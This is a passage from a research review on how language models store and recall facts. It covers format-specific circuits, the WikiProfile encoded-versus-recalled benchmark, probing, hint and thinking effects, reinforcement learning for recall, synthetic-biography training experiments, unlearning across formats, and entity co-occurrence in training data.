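Elhelo and colleagues reject the possibility that the masks mark separate routes out of one shared record. They argue that removing the route for open questions should have impaired answers to every open question, and removing the record should have impaired answers about the fact in every format, but neither happened. That leaves a part tied to both France and open questions. They hold that a part this specific already encodes which fact it serves, so it makes no difference whether one calls it storage or readout.

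The specificity term matters if the question is whether there is a single source of truth. It penalizes any part whose removal hurts the fact in other formats. A shared record of France's capital would be such a part, so the search would exclude it even if it existed. The experiment establishes that format-specific parts exist, but it can't rule out shared ones.

The sufficiency test has a similar gap. The copied activity comes from a run in which the question named France, so a neuron that only passes "Paris" along from elsewhere would restore the answer as well as a neuron that stores it. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may contribute in ways their masks miss, and they do not estimate how many sets of parameters encode a given fact.

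Earlier work on how models recall facts makes partial routes more plausible. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds that a model reaches one answer by adding up several mechanisms, none of which is enough alone. If a model relies on these mechanisms to different degrees in different formats, removing one could make it fail in a single format even if the fact is stored only once. Calderon and colleagues report a related result that fits the rival view. Reverse questions are harder when a model must produce the answer but not in multiple choice, which looks like a failure of recall.

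The best evidence that different questions about an entity draw on something shared comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026). In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they searched Qwen2.5-7B for single neurons that respond steadily to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it. For 131 of 200 popular entities, suppressing the neuron damaged recall about that entity but left the model otherwise working. When they replaced the entity's name with "X" in questions the model could already answer, activating that entity's neuron put a correct answer among the top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron.

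So the model may have one entry point for Obama even if the paths from there to his birthplace differ by format. An entry point for an entity is less than a record of each fact about it, so the two papers don't contradict each other. But Yona and colleagues used few question forms and found much weaker effects in other model families. In their list of neurons, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, which suggests that some of these neurons respond to the last word of the name rather than to the entity.

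The range of facts is narrow too. Elhelo and colleagues trained masks for 17 to 51 facts per relation in each of the three main models, at about ten hours of computing per fact. They kept only facts that the model already answered well in every format. The masks therefore cover well-known facts, on which the model's answers already agree, and do not show how a model stores facts about a company that appeared on only three web pages in its training data.

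### Editing and deleting facts

If facts have format-specific parts, a developer who corrects or deletes a fact by training on questions may leave it intact in other formats. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tried to make Llama3-8B forget 200 famous people, including Stephen King. They measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell in four formats, one of which required the model to spell out the answer character by character.

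| Method | Open question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on refusals such as "I don't know" | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| Training to make texts about the person less likely | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| Redirecting the person's internal representation | 71% | 60% | 25% | 29% |

Refusal training barely affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. This result is weak evidence for separate stores because the training also cut correct answers by 48% on open questions that the model was meant to keep answering. The model had partly learned to refuse open questions, which is different from losing a fact.

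The redirection method bears more directly on storage. It changes one layer so that the internal pattern for Stephen King leads to the pattern for someone else, such as Donald Trump, and the model then answers with facts about Trump. This worked better than the other methods in all four formats, as expected if the formats share an entry point for King, but the effect was uneven across them. Some of the unevenness comes from the measure, since a model that had forgotten everything would still give the correct option its chance share. But that can't explain why answers survived so well when the model had to spell them out.

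Checking an edit to a model requires more than asking the question used to make it. An editor who updates a company's headquarters should also test the new fact with fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and should let the model reason before answering, because reasoning may bring back the old city. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that including intermediate reasoning in training might lead models to store facts in a way that all formats share, but they did not train a model to test this.

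## The view that most facts are stored and recall is what fails

Calderon and colleagues distinguish facts that a model never stored, which they call "empty shelves", from facts that it stored but can't recall, which they call "lost keys". They attribute most of the leading models' errors on facts from Wikipedia to lost keys. If they are right, training on more text would help less than finding better ways to recall facts already stored in the weights.

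### The WikiProfile benchmark

Their evidence comes from WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Each fact has ten questions:

- Two include the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. In one, the model continues the text after "along with bassist". In the other, the passage ends with a question asking for the bassist's name.
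- Four leave the passage out. Two are direct questions, which ask for the bassist, and two are reverse questions, which ask for the band. Each pair has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday wording.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the questions without the passage.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and discarded a fact if a web search found more than one possible answer to any of its questions. Calderon and colleagues then checked 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 of them.

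They put every question to 13 models eight times, with thinking and again without, which produced about 4.5 million responses. A grading model labeled each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or other, a label that covers refusals and irrelevant answers. The grade for a question q is:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Three correct responses, one incorrect and four with the remaining labels give 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The two central definitions use this grade:

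- A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with the passage. Models answer these without thinking, since thinking might let them work out the answer from other facts.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four open questions without the passage.

The reasoning is that one success in a familiar context shows that the fact is in the weights, while real knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. Suppose a model gets these invented results for the Love and Money fact:

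| Question | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 3 / (3 + 5) = 0.38 | not used |
| Passage, then a question | 7 / (7 + 1) = 0.88 | not used |
| Name the bassist, Wikipedia's wording | 7 / (7 + 1) = 0.88 | 8 / (8 + 0) = 1.00 |
| Name the bassist, everyday wording | 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75 | 8 / (8 + 0) = 1.00 |
| Name the band, Wikipedia's wording | 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.43 | 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75 |
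| Name the band, everyday wording | 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25 | 5 / (5 + 2) = 0.71 |

The fact counts as encoded because 0.88 in the second row is enough. It doesn't count as known without thinking, because both questions about the band score below 0.5. With thinking, the model passes all four open questions, so the fact is classed as "recall with thinking". If the last grade had stayed at 0.25, the fact would be a "recall failure". If the model had passed all four without thinking, it would be "direct recall". A fact that fails both passage questions is an "encoding failure", unless the model answers all four open questions correctly after thinking, which counts as "inference without encoding".

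### What the 13 models stored and recalled

The table gives results for six of the models, as shares of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
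| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, though, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25.8% of all facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of such facts, compared with less than 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. This difference is consistent with thinking helping a model find stored facts. It would also appear if models know fewer related facts about the ones they never stored, and so have less to reason from.

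All 13 models date from 2025, so today's leading models may store and recall more. But GPT-5.2 did worse at both than GPT-5, which came out earlier.

Calderon and colleagues also argue that making a model larger adds stored facts without necessarily improving recall. Between the 1-billion-weight and 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the smaller model had encoded far fewer facts, so there were fewer it could fail to recall. As a share of the facts each model encoded, recall failures fell from about 91% to 41%, so on these figures the larger model was also much better at recall.

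Rare facts were encoded almost as often as common ones but were harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues used page views to estimate how common a page's facts are in training text. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% from the least-viewed. Letting the model think before answering reduced that gap from 21 points to 12.5.

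GPT-5 also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. It passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. Thinking narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues attribute the gap to recall because it disappeared when the questions were multiple choice.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

The passage could let a model guess instead of remember. To limit this, Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject answers that were easy to infer, such as "Iran" after a passage that gives the Strait of Hormuz's name in Persian. The filter is imperfect. Under its instructions, a passage about the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens that stops just before "first modern Olympics" is hard enough, but anyone who knows that those Games took place in Athens could fill in the rest.

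Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so a model with little stored knowledge can't work out most of the answers from the passages alone. A larger model has stored more related facts and can use them to make better guesses. Researchers could measure how much this guessing helps by running the test on facts that became public only after a model's training data ends, since the model would have no stored answers to those questions.

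Lucky sampling is a smaller concern, because the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, which requires every graded response to be correct. But a confident guess would also pass this stricter test.

The definitions widen the gap between encoded and known facts. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%. Real results for one fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice. GPT-5 knew about 65% of its encoded facts under the four-question rule and 83% when only the two direct questions counted, so about half of its recall gap comes from requiring the reverse questions. The remaining 17% is a better estimate of how often GPT-5 fails to produce an answer that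 it can produce after reading the passage, though it still requires two successes to count a fact as known and only one to count it as encoded.

Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates for Wikipedia's wording and everyday wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier studies in which rewording a prompt changed the answer, because the two rates would be identical even if each wording failed on a different 10% of facts.

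Models are also relatively likely to store facts from Wikipedia. Developers tend to give it priority in training data, and many other sites copy it, so even an obscure article may appear several times. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other sources.

A more basic limit is that each WikiProfile fact comes from one passage that names both entities. A model that supplies Paterson's name after that passage has stored something from it, but may not have combined this with what other documents say about him. The result also fits the view that models store facts separately for each way of asking. If a model can recall a fact only in its original paragraph, it may have stored the fact for that context. Calderon and colleagues conclude that stored facts seem to remain tied to the conditions in which the model learned them.

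### Correct answers that models rank highly but don't give

Other studies look for stored facts without supplying the passage. The earliest, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), shares three of WikiProfile's five authors, so the two are not fully independent. *Inside-Out* asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

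They then scored every answer in two ways. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked if it is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity. They trained it on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure knowledge, they paired each right answer with each wrong one and calculated K, the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

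One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B usually answered BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. There were two correct candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put three of the eight pairs in the right order, so K = 0.375. Ranking them by the probe's scores put all eight in the right order, so K = 1, although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

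On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

This is good evidence that models store some facts they fail to recall, but it doesn't show that the correct fact is stored for most wrong answers. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions, and the probe picked out the correct answer for at most about a sixth of those questions. A better probe might find more, but some of the successes may be luck, which is more likely when the model produced few different wrong answers.

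*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct answer. In one case the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and "Saint", "St" and "C" together had a probability of about 0.5. The model instead began with the wrong token "Mos", which had a probability of 0.31, because the correct probability was split among three tokens.

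In nine instruction-tuned models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers occurred even though the model gave correct first tokens a probability of at least 0.2, and this share rose with model size. That range overstates the evidence for stored facts, because in about four-fifths of these errors the model began with a correct token and then went wrong, as when it says "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is little evidence that the model knew the answer was Smith. Only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers began with a wrong token despite substantial probability on correct ones.

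### Giving the model the start of the answer

If a model has stored an answer but can't begin producing it, a small hint should help. Sok, Yeom and colleagues supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026). They tested 16 open models on three sets of English questions, counting only answers of two or more tokens. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random token lowered accuracy.

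The hint also gives information away. Given that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", a model might guess Paris without having stored the fact. To test this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and gave each question both its own first token and its partner's. They matched the pairs so that the model had assigned both tokens about equal probability. If the hint only narrowed the guesses, the model should continue "P" to Paris and "L" to London with equal confidence. The four models they tested continued the correct token more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is real but modest, so much of the improvement could still come from the information in the hint.

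They also gave the models 16 attempts to reach the same answers with written reasoning but no hint. Llama 3.1 8B was right at least once for 77% of the errors that the hint had fixed, and the 70B version for 62%. Sok and colleagues take such a success as a sign that the model encodes the fact, a criterion they credit to Calderon and colleagues. But WikiProfile measures encoding with thinking turned off, because a model that reasons can reach a correct answer by inference or a good guess.

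A similar experiment used ordinary words instead of facts about entities. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six models definitions and selected the words that a model failed to name in 21 attempts. Giving the first letter raised success in English by 50 points compared with trying again. The researchers say their controls can't distinguish retrieving a word from searching among words that fit the letter and the definition.

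The multiple-choice test by Xia and colleagues is also relevant to WikiProfile's reverse questions. When they replaced the right word with a wrong one that suited the definition, models picked the wrong word 28% to 41% of the time. A model can therefore do well on multiple choice partly by judging which option fits, so its success is weak evidence that it stored the answer.

### Thinking and reinforcement learning

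WikiProfile shows that thinking helps with simple facts, but it doesn't show how. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, sampling up to 100 answers per question. For every model, thinking increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer, in some cases nearly doubling it. Questions that needed several steps showed no sign of benefiting more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts can't be the main explanation of the gain.

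Some of the gain from thinking comes from extra computation. The team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less. Real thinking did better than the filler, and making the filler very long reduced its benefit.

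Related facts also help recall. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the fact that stated the answer from that list and gave the model the rest with thinking off, and it again answered correctly. This looks like recall prompted by context, though it would also fit Elhelo and colleagues' suggestion that thinking draws on facts stored for several formats.

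The method has a drawback, because the model can invent the facts it uses as prompts. On EntityQuestions, 71% of answers were correct when all the facts in the thinking were true, compared with 32% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained among answers to the same question.

Training can also improve recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, improved how they reason when recalling facts.

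In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models with 7 to 8 billion weights to recall facts without any thinking. They rewarded only correct short answers and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to the starting level. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers left it at 29.5%.

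Since the training questions didn't contain the tested facts, the models must have improved at either recalling stored facts or guessing. The evidence from repeated sampling favors recall. With 256 attempts per question, the original models found nearly as many correct answers as the trained ones, so the training mostly made rare correct answers common. The trained models also answered 6% to 13% of the questions that the original models had got wrong in all 128 attempts. Neither result completely rules out guessing, because a model that guesses widely will sometimes be right within 256 attempts.

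The hardest questions, which the model failed in all 128 attempts, made up about 18% of the training questions, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the improvement from training on all the data. Yang and colleagues found that the model occasionally answered some of these questions correctly during training, and that the rewards then made correct answers more frequent.

The approach brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where the original models answered only about 4% to 5% of questions correctly. Some of those facts may be stored but too hard to retrieve for training with rewards to help, though many are probably missing from models of this size.

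## Whether training gathers an entity's scattered mentions into one store

To test whether a model combines facts from different documents, researchers need to know which documents mention a given person. They rarely know this for ordinary web text, so several groups have invented people, written documents about them and trained models on those documents.

### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) gave each of 100,000 invented people a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Five more sentences, which use "she" instead of her name, describe her birth in Princeton, her study of communications at MIT and her job at Meta in Menlo Park. Each sentence follows one of about 50 templates.

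Researchers trained models from scratch on biographies of a group of people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the group, and tested them on questions about the other half.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in random order | 4.4% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
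| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

The models trained on single biographies had learned the text itself. They predicted the first token of each attribute from the words before it with over 99% accuracy, but they mostly failed when asked for Forger's birth city. A model with 682 million weights still failed after 1,350 passes through the data. More than half of the few correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name.

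To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the network's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had seen only one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, a probe for the employer did little better than guessing until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied communications at MIT, works at Meta". That is enough to continue the biography, but a question that includes only Forger's name lacks the other details the model relies on.

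With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly right after the name. Shuffling matters because any fact can come first, so the name is the only clue that always precedes the employer. In a second test, the input was just the name, and the probes' accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy at answering questions.

The city of work, which depends entirely on the employer (everyone at Meta works in Menlo Park), was an exception. In models trained on five wordings in a fixed order, with the full name in every sentence, probes placed right after the name predicted the other attributes with at least 98% accuracy but the city of work with only 59%. The models had tied the city partly to the company. A well-designed knowledge graph would also tie the city to the company, storing Meta's location once, but a model that does this needs two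 steps to answer a question about Forger's city.

Text about other people can also help a model answer questions about a person. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned only on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to attach facts to names, and then done so for people with less coverage too. If this carries over to real training, a model may not need many documents about an obscure person, provided it was trained on many varied documents of the same kind about others.

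These experiments test whether repetition in varied forms ties facts to a name. They don't test whether training combines scattered facts, though they are often taken as evidence that it does. Every biography contains all six attributes, so the model never has to combine a birthplace from one document with an employer from another. A store of facts about Forger would need ties between her name and each fact, but the model could form all of them from any one of her biographies.

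### How facts about individuals emerge during training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a similar model through training. They put the person's full name in every sentence and tested the model on each person with sentence templates it hadn't seen for that person, so reciting a memorized sentence wouldn't help.

Learning went through three stages. The model first learned how common each answer is. If 200 birth cities are equally common, predicting from these frequencies alone gives an average loss of ln 200, or about 5.3, on the city. Performance then stayed at that level for a long time before the model learned which city belonged to which person.

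The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the model must process text about the same person several times before it can identify the attributes as specific to that person. They also found that the attention patterns needed for recall form during the plateau. When they copied attention patterns from a model that had passed the plateau into a new model, the new model had no plateau.

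Uneven data shortened the plateau, because a few people appeared often in the data and the model learned from them how to recall facts. But it then learned facts about the rarer people more slowly. The shorter plateau fits the celebrity result, since attention patterns learned from well-covered people can also be used to recall facts about everyone else.

Later training can also damage what a model has learned. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people, its memories of the earlier ones quickly deteriorated. In real training, such forgetting could make it harder for a model to combine facts about a minor figure whose mentions are far apart, though a large and varied training set repeats many older facts.

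### Splitting the facts across documents

A direct test would put each of Forger's six attributes in a separate document. A brief literature search found no biography experiment that does exactly this, though one may exist. The closest is BioCite, a data set that *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) introduced to teach models to cite their sources.

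BioCite takes its facts from biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. Each of its 100,000 documents contains some facts about two to four people, and each fact appears in only one document, so a person's facts are mostly spread across different documents. For example, one document has Lora Johnston's birth date and employer alongside facts about three other people. The researchers also added copies of each document with the sentences shuffled.

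TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights already trained on ordinary text, made ten training passes over these documents. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the documents, it answered 80.9% of questions about the other half correctly. Inserting document labels after every sentence raised accuracy to 88.8%.

So a model can learn facts about a person from separate documents. This may be largely because every sentence in BioCite gives the person's full name. Each question tests only one fact, so a model with six unconnected facts about Johnston could do as well as one that had gathered them together.

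Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *EpiK-Eval*, directly tested whether models gather facts scattered across training documents. They wrote 1,800 short stories, such as one about the days Tom went fishing or hiking. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on whole stories and another on the same stories cut into 6,800 one-sentence documents with titles like "Tom's Vacation, Part 2/3". To answer "How many times did Tom go fishing?", a model had to recite the whole story and then count.

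Models trained on cut-up stories did much worse than those trained on whole ones and invented more sentences. When they recited a story correctly, they reasoned about it as well as the others, so the difficulty was in recalling the pieces together. The researchers extrapolate that a model trained on cut-up stories would need 172 billion weights to match one with 80 million weights trained on whole stories. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards links between documents only if the links help to predict the next word.

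Another possible cause is that the models never practiced assembling an answer from separate documents. The example questions and answers used in training concerned other stories, which the models never saw as documents, so the models learned only what an answer looks like.

The group's later experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025), included such practice. The researchers invented between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists, each with one to eight diary entries, and made every entry a separate document. For 90% of the diarists, training also included a request such as "Recall all of Tom's diary entries, in order", with the right answer. An answer about one of the remaining 10% counted as correct only if it had every entry, no extra ones and no errors.

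OPT-125M, a model with 125 million weights, got 91.94% of these answers right after training on 32,000 diarists. A version trained from scratch reached 82.19%. This is the clearest evidence that a model can gather one person's scattered documents. Recalling eight entries was no harder than recalling one. Models that failed usually recalled the entries accurately but produced too many or too few.

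Merging each diarist's entries into a single document still improved every model's results. The gap was largest for the Flan-T5 models, which were nearly perfect with merged diaries. The smallest Flan-T5 model scored only 13.12% with separate entries and 32,000 diarists.

The diaries also make mentions easier to gather than real text does. Each entry starts with the diarist's name and a number, so a model can get from "Tom's Diary Entry 2" to "Tom's Diary Entry 3" by counting. When the researchers supplied the second entry, the models went on to the third. Real documents about Vannevar Bush aren't numbered in sequence, and some call him only "the director".

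### When the model learns the same fact twice

A single store holds each fact only once, so it should have an advantage over separate associations when space is limited. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) tested whether training produces such a store.

Researchers invented 15,000 people, enough to strain the capacity of a model with 35 million weights, and wrote each fact in two formats, biographies and question-and-answer pairs. A model trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of facts in biography form. Adding the question-and-answer pairs to the training data lowered this to 18.8%, while recall in question form was almost perfect. If both formats had used one store, the second should have needed very little extra space.

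For comparison, Howe and Wingate trained a model in which the two formats had separate vocabularies, so "Princeton" in a biography and "Princeton" in an answer were unrelated tokens. That model couldn't share anything between formats, yet it recalled 51.5% of the facts in biography form, more than the model trained on both formats in the ordinary way.

This seems to conflict with another of Allen-Zhu and Li's results. They trained a model on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people, and it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. But their model had 124 million weights, and the test people appeared in only one format. Together, the results suggest that a model can learn to carry facts from one format to another and still store a fact twice when the fact appears in both. A large model may have room for two copies, so good performance in both formats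 wouldn't show that it had merged them.

Howe and Wingate also trained models on ordinary web text written in several artificial copies of the vocabulary. With eight copies, one small model needed five times as many training steps as with one copy to reach the same loss. When all copies of a word started with the same internal values, the slowdown disappeared. An efficient shared arrangement was therefore possible, but training from the usual random starting values didn't produce it.

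Direct translations between the copies often didn't help. Models quickly learned to translate but kept separate representations of the same text. In a model with about a billion weights, translations helped with eight vocabularies, but only when they made up at least half of the data. They didn't help with two vocabularies.

Howe and Wingate acknowledge that completely separate vocabularies are an extreme case. "Vannevar Bush" and "Dr. Bush", for example, share a surname, which gives a model a clue that they may be the same person. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn that two expressions correspond without using that correspondence to store their shared content once.

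### Rewriting documents to make the links explicit

If models don't connect facts reliably, a developer can write the connections into the training text. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called EntiGraph. A language model lists the important entities in each document of a small collection, then writes a new text about how each pair or group of three is related in that document.

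GPT-4-turbo produced 455 million tokens of new text from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the new text, then tested it on four-option questions about the original documents without showing it those documents.

| What Llama 3 8B had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its original training | 39.49% |
| Further training on the EntiGraph text | 56.22% |
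| Original training, plus passages found by search | 60.35% |

Further training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse. Training on simple paraphrases improved it much more slowly than training on EntiGraph's text, so the team stopped producing paraphrases at 38 million tokens.

Yang and colleagues explain the improvement with a simple model of learning. Suppose the documents link A to B and B to C. Training teaches those two links but not a link from A to C, which the model learns only when a new text states it. They treat knowledge as a table with a 1 for each pair of entities whose relation the model knows. After t rounds of rewriting, the share of 1s is about:

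Acc(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of pairs linked in the original documents, and C is the further share that rewriting can eventually add, because a chain of links already connects the two members of each pair. The sum describes how quickly rewriting adds pairs from different groups, where μ(k) is the proportion of pairs in group k and aₖ is the chance that one round adds a given pair from that group. The curve fits the measured accuracy well.

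The fit doesn't prove that ordinary training fails to make these connections, because the formula assumes that failure. The model could also reason in writing before answering, so it could have connected facts then. EntiGraph works on one document at a time. If one document credits Bush with "As We May Think" and another gives his birthplace as Everett, EntiGraph won't write a text that connects the essay to Everett.

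Some of the benefit could come from each fact appearing in many different sentences. *It's All Training* (2026) reports a similar benefit on a larger scale. Its models were trained on synthetic text based on 52,183 Wikipedia articles, and they answered questions about entities from those articles more accurately than models of similar size trained on 10 to 140 times as many tokens.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) does cover links between documents, because it trains a model to write a new document related to an existing one. Here too, part of the combining happens in the training text before the final model trains on it.

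### Tracing mentions through Wikipedia

Real documents are much more varied than invented biographies, which repeat a few sentence patterns. To study real documents, researchers need to know which passages mention an entity, including those that don't use its usual name.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labeled about 400 million entity mentions in English Wikipedia with Wikidata identifiers. It used Wikipedia's hyperlinks, software that matches a name to the most suitable entity in context, and software that groups expressions referring to the same thing.

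The article on the American football player Josh Allen shows why Gottesman and colleagues needed hyperlinks, matching software and grouping software. A hyperlink identifies "Buffalo Bills" as his team. The grouping software connects this to other mentions of the team, such as "the Bills", "the team" and "Buffalo" in "his Buffalo tenure". But when the article describes a company "based in Buffalo", it means the city, and the matching software gives that mention a different identifier. A simple text search would miss "the team" and confuse the two meanings of "Buffalo". When Gottesman and colleagues retrieved many passages per entity, over 97% of the passages their method found were correct, compared with 27% for a text search that ignored capitalization and included alternative names.

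They then trained 12 models, with up to a billion weights, on the same Wikipedia text. The models never saw the identifiers, which were used only to track what each model had read and when. They divided Wikipedia into 10.5 million chunks, each from a single article, so they could count how many chunks mentioned both entities in a fact.

The number of chunks mentioning both entities in a fact was a better predictor of whether a model knew the fact than the number mentioning either entity alone, or than Wikipedia page views. The best overall accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure entities, was 7.4%, but it was 66% when the two entities often appeared together. Larger models did better on facts whose entities appeared together in at least 100 chunks, but hardly better on rarer ones.

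Models sometimes forgot even frequent facts. Between checkpoints, the largest model both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. It forgot 5.2% of facts whose entities appeared together in more than 1,000 chunks, yet learned 8% of facts whose entities appeared together in ten or fewer.

The way the text refers to entities may be part of the explanation. Among frequent facts, both entities were named explicitly, rather than called "he" or "the team", in a larger share of training steps for facts the model had learned than for facts it hadn't. The difference was greatest for facts whose entities shared more than 1,000 chunks, and absent for the rarest facts. This is only a correlation, but Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support the explanation, because replacing pronouns with full names made facts easier to recall. The correlation is also what one would expect if a model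 attaches facts to names and doesn't always link words like "he" to the right name.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar pattern in much larger models. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, they counted the training documents that contained both the entity in a question and the answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count. When they retrained a model without such documents, it did worse on the affected questions, so the documents themselves made a difference. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts sentences that name both entities, rather than whole documents.

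### What could explain the effect of frequency

These results don't establish that a model combines documents. There are at least three reasons why it might recall Bush's birthplace better after reading more about him:

- Consolidation: each document adds to what the model has stored about Bush, and a richer store makes every fact about him easier to learn or recall.
- Repeated co-occurrence: each passage with both "Bush" and "Everett" strengthens the link between the two names, whether or not the model has a wider store about Bush.
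- One clear statement: the model learns the fact from a single document that states it plainly, and more documents make it likelier that one of them does.

The last explanation alone can account for a smooth rise with frequency. If each document has a 2% chance of stating the fact clearly, the chance that at least one of n documents does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for 10 documents and 87% for 100.

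The explanations make different predictions about changes to the training text.

| Change | Consolidation | Co-occurrence | One clear statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add documents about Bush that don't mention Everett | Recall improves | No change | No change |
| Add passages that name both but don't say he was born there | Recall improves | Recall improves | No change |
| Repeat a document that already states the fact clearly | Little change | Recall improves | Little change |

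Counting documents can't separate the effect of co-occurrence from the effect of a clear statement, because famous people have more documents of every kind. Removing documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did, shows that the documents matter, but it removes both the co-occurrence and the clear statement.

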